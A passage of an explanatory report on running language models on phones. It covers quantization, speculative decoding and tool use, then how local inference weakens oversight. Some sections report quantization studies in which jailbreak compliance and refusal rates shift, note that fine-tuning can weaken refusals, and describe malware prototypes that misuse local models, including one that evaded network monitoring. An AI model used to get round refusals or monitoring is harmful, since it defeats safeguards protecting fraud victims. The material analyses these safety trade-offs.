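In its mobile format, E2B needs less memory than the mixed-precision Gemma 2B, which takes 1.34 GB and has about half as many parameters. Part of the saving comes from storing some layers at 2 bits. With the simple rounding method described earlier, 2 bits allow only the integers −1, 0 and 1. The step in that example becomes 0.635, and the weight of 0.302 rounds to zero. Errors this large make it important for the model to adapt to rounding during training. Google says the retrained models perform nearly identically to the originals, but its overview includes no scores for the mobile format.

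The rest of the saving comes from leaving data in storage. The model card on Hugging Face lists 0.8 GB of weights in memory for text and another 1.12 GB of embeddings that the engine memory-maps, so the operating system reads parts of the file only when they are used. LiteRT-LM also loads the parts for images and sound only on demand. The E2B download is therefore larger than the memory figures suggest, at 2.58 GB according to Google.

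### Multi-token prediction

Multi-token prediction gets more than one token out of each decoding pass.

Google's *Speed-up Gemma 4 with Multi-Token Prediction* describes how a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model then checks all the guesses in a single pass. As in prefill, the main model can use each weight it fetches for several tokens. If the draft is "lunch on Sunday", with one token per word, and the main model would have written "lunch on Saturday", the main model accepts the first two tokens and replaces the third with its own. The pass produces three tokens instead of one, and the text is the same as the main model would have written alone.

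The drafter has to be fast, or it would use up the time it saves. Gemma 4's drafter shares the main model's input embeddings and starts from the output of the main model's last layer. In E2B and E4B, it also picks likely groups of tokens and scores only the tokens in those groups instead of the whole vocabulary. LiteRT-LM runs both models on the same processor to avoid moving data between processors.

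Zhu and colleagues report decoding up to 2.2 times as fast on the GPU of a Galaxy S26 Ultra. If that applies to the 52 tokens per second that E2B reaches without the method, the best case is about 114 tokens per second, and the email summary would take about 2.5 seconds in total. The gain depends on how often the main model accepts the draft, and predictable text benefits most. They give no average.

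Google also added multi-token prediction to Gemini Nano. *Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction* (Cohen and Ramanovich, 2026) describes freezing the weights of Nano v3 and training only a small drafter attached to its final layers. The drafter reads the main model's KV cache instead of building its own, and the whole design saves up to 130 MB compared with a separate drafter. The phone generated nearly two extra tokens per pass when summarizing notifications and proofreading.

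Cohen and Ramanovich found that the new method was faster than using a separate draft model by 50% or more on the Pixel 9, depending on the task. Separate draft models already speed up decoding, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 2.2 times speedup from Zhu and colleagues, who compared the method with no drafting at all.

Google rolled out the feature to Pixel 9 and 10 phones, and apps that used Gemini Nano got faster without any work by their developers. Developers who use LiteRT-LM have to turn the feature on, which takes two lines of configuration.

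### The Pixel's TPU

Many newer phones have a neural processing unit (NPU), a processor built for the arithmetic that neural networks use. Google calls the one in its Pixel phones a TPU. Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* that Google released a version of Gemma 4 E2B for the TPU in July 2026. Google's demonstrations on a Pixel 10 included planning a trip and switching Wi-Fi on or off by voice, all without a connection.

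Since 24 November 2026, developers have also been able to prepare their own fine-tuned versions of E2B for the chips in the Pixel 10 and 11, according to Google's *Tensor SDK Beta release notes* (2026). The licence for these tools lets developers run benchmarks internally but not publish the results. Independent tests of the TPU, like those of Google's GPU and CPU code, will therefore be hard to find.

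### Tool use and the AI Edge Gallery

A language model can only write text, so it can't switch on Wi-Fi or add a calendar entry by itself. With tool use, also called function calling, the developer gives the model a list of functions. The model writes a request for one of them in a fixed format, the app carries it out, and the model can use the result in its answer. LiteRT-LM can restrict the model to tokens that fit the format, which prevents malformed requests, but the model can still choose the wrong function.

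Brick reported that before fine-tuning, FunctionGemma, a model with 270 million parameters, succeeded in about 46% of attempts at tasks such as adding a calendar entry. His team fine-tuned it on training examples written by a larger Gemini model. Success then rose above 90% for eight of the ten functions they tried, and into the 80s for the other two. He did not say how many test requests these figures were based on. The model is small enough for older phones, and on a Pixel 7 it decodes at about 140 tokens per second.

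Google demonstrates larger models in the AI Edge Gallery, an app for Android and iPhone that runs models offline and lets users load their own. It began as a showcase for the MediaPipe API and now uses LiteRT-LM, or AICore on phones that have it. With Gemma 4, Google added "skills", sets of instructions and small programs that users can install from a web address. To keep the prompt short, the app includes only a brief description of each skill at first and loads the full instructions when the model picks one.

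The app turns on about eight skills by default, and Brick found that the 4-billion-parameter model chose among them reasonably well. A user could ask for a fact from Wikipedia and then, in a second message, ask to see the place on a map. The model could use several skills for a single answer only some of the time.

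## What local inference means for oversight and misuse

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can watch for abuse, block a user and replace a faulty model in one place. With local inference, it loses some or all of these powers, depending on who controls the model file.

### The same request by three routes

Someone might ask a model to write a text message that impersonates a bank and pressures the recipient into giving up a password. That request could reach closely related models by all three routes. Google serves Gemma 4 from its own servers and based Nano 4 on the two small versions of Gemma 4, which anyone can also download and run offline with LiteRT-LM.

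| | Gemma 4 on Google's servers | Gemini Nano through AICore | Gemma 4 offline in a developer's app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the request | The app and Google | The app and the phone's AICore service | The app |
| What can refuse it | The model and any filter on Google's servers | The model and AICore's filters | The model and any filter the developer adds |
| Who can log it | The developer and Google | The developer (AICore stores no input or output) | The developer |
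| Who can ban the user | The developer; Google can cut off the whole app | The developer | The developer, if the app has accounts |
| Who can correct or withdraw the model | Google, for everyone at once | Google, through an update to each phone | The developer, through an app update that does not reach copies saved elsewhere |

Google's rules apply to every request on the hosted route. When a developer, Dawid_M, asked about this on Google's forum in *GEMMA API. Important question*, the reply was that Gemma falls under Google's API terms and prohibited-use policy when Google hosts it, as opposed to when a developer downloads the weights.

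Google controls the model in AICore but does not see the requests sent to it. Sherwood and Lee listed safety filters among AICore's features in 2024. But if AICore refuses the bank message, Google has no record that would show whether the same person then tried fifty other wordings.

Oversight of offline use depends on who controls the app. In someone else's app, the developer can still filter requests, log them and collect the logs when the phone reconnects. When people load the model file into their own program, nobody else filters or logs their requests, and the only remaining safeguard is the model's own refusals.

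### Safety training after quantization

Safety training changes the weights, so every copy of the model file includes its effects. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 without safety filters, which makes the results relevant to offline use, where there may be no filters. The model card reports "minimal policy violations" at all model sizes and major improvements over earlier Gemma models. It gives no violation rates, so an outsider can't tell how often the model would write the bank message. The card's list of harmful content also omits fraud, although the list is not meant to be complete.

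Most phones run a quantized copy of a model, which may behave differently from the original. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 4-bit copies of three chat models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, with their originals. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and the 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not simply become safer.

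Qwen2.5 3B changed in the opposite direction. In a separate test of how easily its refusals can be overcome, the share of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2% by an AI judge's count. By Kaya's own labels, the rise was 19.4 points, with a margin of 6 to 33 points. Neither Qwen3 4B nor any of the 8-bit copies showed a significant change.

Kaya also altered the weights of the two affected models at random, by as much as rounding had. Across six random versions of each model, the average shift was close to zero. So the shifts came from the particular rounding errors in each copy, and a developer can't predict them from the number of bits.

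*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger effects in an audit of 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, refusal rates for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality held steady or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample data to decide how to round. One of the seven was a GPTQ copy of Phi-2, which the MediaPipe API supported at launch, and its refusal rate fell by 55 points. In llama.cpp's common 4-bit format, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points, as scored by an AI judge.

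The two studies got opposite results even with the same model and method. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused 21 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied with jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often. The studies used different prompts and made their copies separately, so both results can be right.

Neither study tested Gemma or Google's conversion tools, and Kaya did not cover quantization-aware training, which Google used for the mobile versions of Gemma 4. The findings are a good reason to test those versions for safety, but they don't show that the versions are less safe.

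### How an ordinary developer reshapes a model

The FormAI app gives coaching feedback on videos of a golf swing, a basketball shot or a run. It used to send every video to Gemini in the cloud. *Running golf swing analysis on an Android device* (O'Reilly, August 2026) describes an option that keeps golf videos on the phone.

Gemma 4 E4B gave fairly generic advice on its own, so the developers had Gemini write critiques of a set of golf clips and trained Gemma to imitate those critiques. They trained a LoRA adapter of 4.5 million weights, 0.057% of the model's 7.9 billion, on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. The app runs the fine-tuned model with LiteRT-LM. O'Reilly's earlier sample app used the models built into iOS and Android, where a developer can't control the model's knowledge.

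Fine-tuning gives developers a model that suits their task, and the user gains privacy. The developers also take over safety testing from Google, because Google's results describe the weights before fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's refusals. *Q-realign* (2026) reports that a repair made during quantization restored the safety training of a fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model in under 40 minutes on one gaming GPU. This could help a careful developer, but someone who wants the bank message has no reason to use it.

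### Licences, app stores and hosting sites

The bank message would have broken the rules for the original Gemma, because Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* of 21 February 2024 banned using the model for dangerous, illegal or malicious activities. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still cover the models before Gemma 4, require anyone who shares a copy to pass on the restrictions. Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", and if it ends a user's licence, the user must delete all copies. But Google has no connection to a file on an offline phone, so it would have to discover the breach some other way and then rely on the courts.

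Gemma 4 has no such rules. Google released it on 2 April 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and described this on its open-source blog as freedom from "prescriptive terms of service". Anyone may use, change and redistribute the model, subject to conditions such as keeping the legal notices. The licence doesn't list prohibited uses or let Google order copies deleted. Sending the bank message would still be fraud, but it would not breach the licence. A fraudster would probably have ignored the old terms, so the change matters more for businesses that follow licences and for hosting sites, which could cite the old terms when they removed a model.

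Google Play holds developers responsible for what their AI features generate, requires them to give users a way to report offensive output, and can remove apps that break its rules. These rules don't cover web pages or Android apps installed from outside the store. Some apps, including Google's AI Edge Gallery, also let users load their own models, which the store can't review in advance.

Hosting sites can take a model down or require users to log in to download it, but they don't catch everything. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them. The malware threatened the people who downloaded it, which is a different problem from a user misusing a sound model. Removing a model also leaves existing copies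 in place. By April 2026, Google counted more than 400 million downloads of Gemma models and over 100,000 variants.

### Whom the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company that puts the model on the market. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists Google Ireland Limited as the provider of Gemma 4. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, scored this summary at 89 out of 100 for transparency and 66 for usefulness.

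The Act's open-source exemption frees model providers from the duties to keep documentation and inform downstream companies. It applies if the licence allows anyone to use, modify and share the model, and if the weights and information about the architecture and use are public. Apache 2.0 fits this description better than the older Gemma terms, which prohibit certain uses. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and provide a training summary.

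The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with E4B's 4.5 billion effective parameters would need about 370 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, far more than developers are known to use.

| Role | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
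| Model provider | Google, for Gemma 4 | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Fine-tuner | FormAI's developers | None as a model provider, unless the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the original training compute |
| App maker | FormAI's developers | Those for AI systems, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI; many more in high-risk uses such as hiring |
| Runtime maker | Google, for LiteRT-LM | None for general-purpose models |

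The one-third threshold comes from guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, and a training run on a laptop falls several orders of magnitude below it. None of these duties requires anyone to monitor what an offline user types.

### How far phone-sized models trail the frontier

A model's limited ability constrains misuse even when a user ignores the rules. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap between open models and the best closed ones at four months overall in May 2026 and six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October. The leading open models are much too large for a phone. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming GPU could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier.

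GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, allows a rough comparison for models that run on phones. Gemma 4 E4B scored 58.6% in April 2026. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54% in June 2024 and an updated version scored 60% that October, so E4B was about a year and a half to two years behind. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) gives a similar gap for a larger model. Qwen3.5 9B, quantized to run on an iPhone 17 Pro, scored 79% in August 2026, a score Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached in February 2025.

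The real gap is probably wider, because developers often tune small models for well-known tests. Artificial Analysis found that phone-sized models score near zero on long tasks with many steps. On its test of factual knowledge, the best one that ran on the iPhone answered 15% of questions correctly.

These weaknesses offer little protection against the bank message, which is short and needs no specialist knowledge. They are a much bigger obstacle to harms that take expertise and weeks of work, such as making a biological weapon.

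In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models for eight weeks of tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit is quite possible.

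The participants used the frontier models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off. These were large hosted models, so the trial bears only indirectly on phones. The best of them scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, and a weaker model like E4B would presumably help a beginner less. But if phone-sized models stay a year and a half to two years behind the frontier on this test, they will match the mid-2025 frontier scores in the first half of 2027.

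### Malicious software that used a local model

The best-known case, PromptLock, was a research prototype. The security company ESET discovered and named it, announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware, and learned two days later that it came from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and SecurityWeek pointed out that typical computers lack the resources to run it. At 4 bits per weight, the model needs about 11 GB, more than twice as much as Gemma 4 E4B.

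*Living off the Local Model* (Lucas, 2026) describes a research prototype that misused Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano against a simulated target, in a way that was not visible to network monitoring. Google's control over the model therefore does not by itself let a company's security team see what the model is doing.

Other malware depends on hosted models. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a program that queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini. Providers can cut off such a program if they detect it, but CLOSEDQUORUM can keep running when one of its four models is unavailable.

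*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) gives some idea of how common real attacks are. Of 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way, only 12 appeared on computers belonging to customers of Palo Alto Networks, the security company behind the study. The rest, about 97%, appeared only in test environments and on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. The count covers only one company's customers and does not separate local models from hosted ones.

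Malware leaves a file for researchers to find, but when someone uses a model on an offline phone to write a fake bank message, the recipient sees only the text and can't tell which model wrote it, if any. The lack of reports of such misuse is therefore weak evidence that it is rare.

### Privacy and independence against monitoring and recall

Many people have good reasons to keep their text off a company's servers. A lawyer may want to summarise a client's letter, or a patient may want to ask about a symptom. A provider that stores prompts can lose them in a breach or have to hand them to a court. Local inference avoids this and works without a connection. It also frees developers from relying on a hosted provider, which can raise its prices or withdraw a model, because a downloaded file keeps working.

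A provider that hosts a model can see patterns of abuse across requests. One message impersonating a bank might be for a fraud-awareness course, but ten thousand variations from the same account almost certainly are not. The provider can also fix a newly discovered flaw for everyone in a single update, whereas a flawed model that people have downloaded stays in use until they replace it.

Supporters of local models can reply that monitoring mostly catches offenders who choose a monitored service, while everyone else on it gives up privacy. Phone networks and banks can also catch fraud later, by blocking the message or stopping the transfer. Critics can answer that many offenders use whatever is easiest, so monitoring prevents some harm even when people could avoid it. Later defences are also less useful against a rare disaster than against common fraud, because there may be no second chance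 to respond.

AICore is a partial compromise, but developers who use it remain dependent on Google.

The disagreement depends largely on what small models can do. The privacy of ordinary users matters a great deal if the models add little beyond scam messages and similar text, but the fact that no one can recall them becomes much more serious if they become able to help substantially with rare, severe harms.

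### How much risk a runtime adds

Without LiteRT-LM, the weights would still be public, and people could run them with llama.cpp, MLC LLM or ExecuTorch. Artificial Analysis used llama.cpp for its phone tests, and 33 of the 41 quantized models it scored ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. Google's speed advantage hardly matters for misuse. At the decode speeds given earlier for Llama 3.2 3B on a Qualcomm GPU, a 100-token bank message would take 3.3 seconds with ML Drift and 4.0 seconds with llama.cpp.

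A fraudster does not need to run a model on a phone, because a laptop or gaming GPU can run a better one and the victim receives the same kind of text. The exception is malware that runs a model on the victim's own device, where an already installed model saves the attacker a large download. That concern applies more to Gemini Nano in Chrome than to MediaPipe, a library that developers add to their apps.

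A runtime can still add some risk by making local models easier to use. The AI Edge Gallery requires no programming, and a web page can run a model without the user installing anything. Google could ship LiteRT-LM with a safety filter on by default. Anyone could remove the filter, since the code is open source, but it would protect users of apps whose developers never thought to add one. Publishing the weights matters far more for misuse, because every runtime depends on them and Google can't undo the release.
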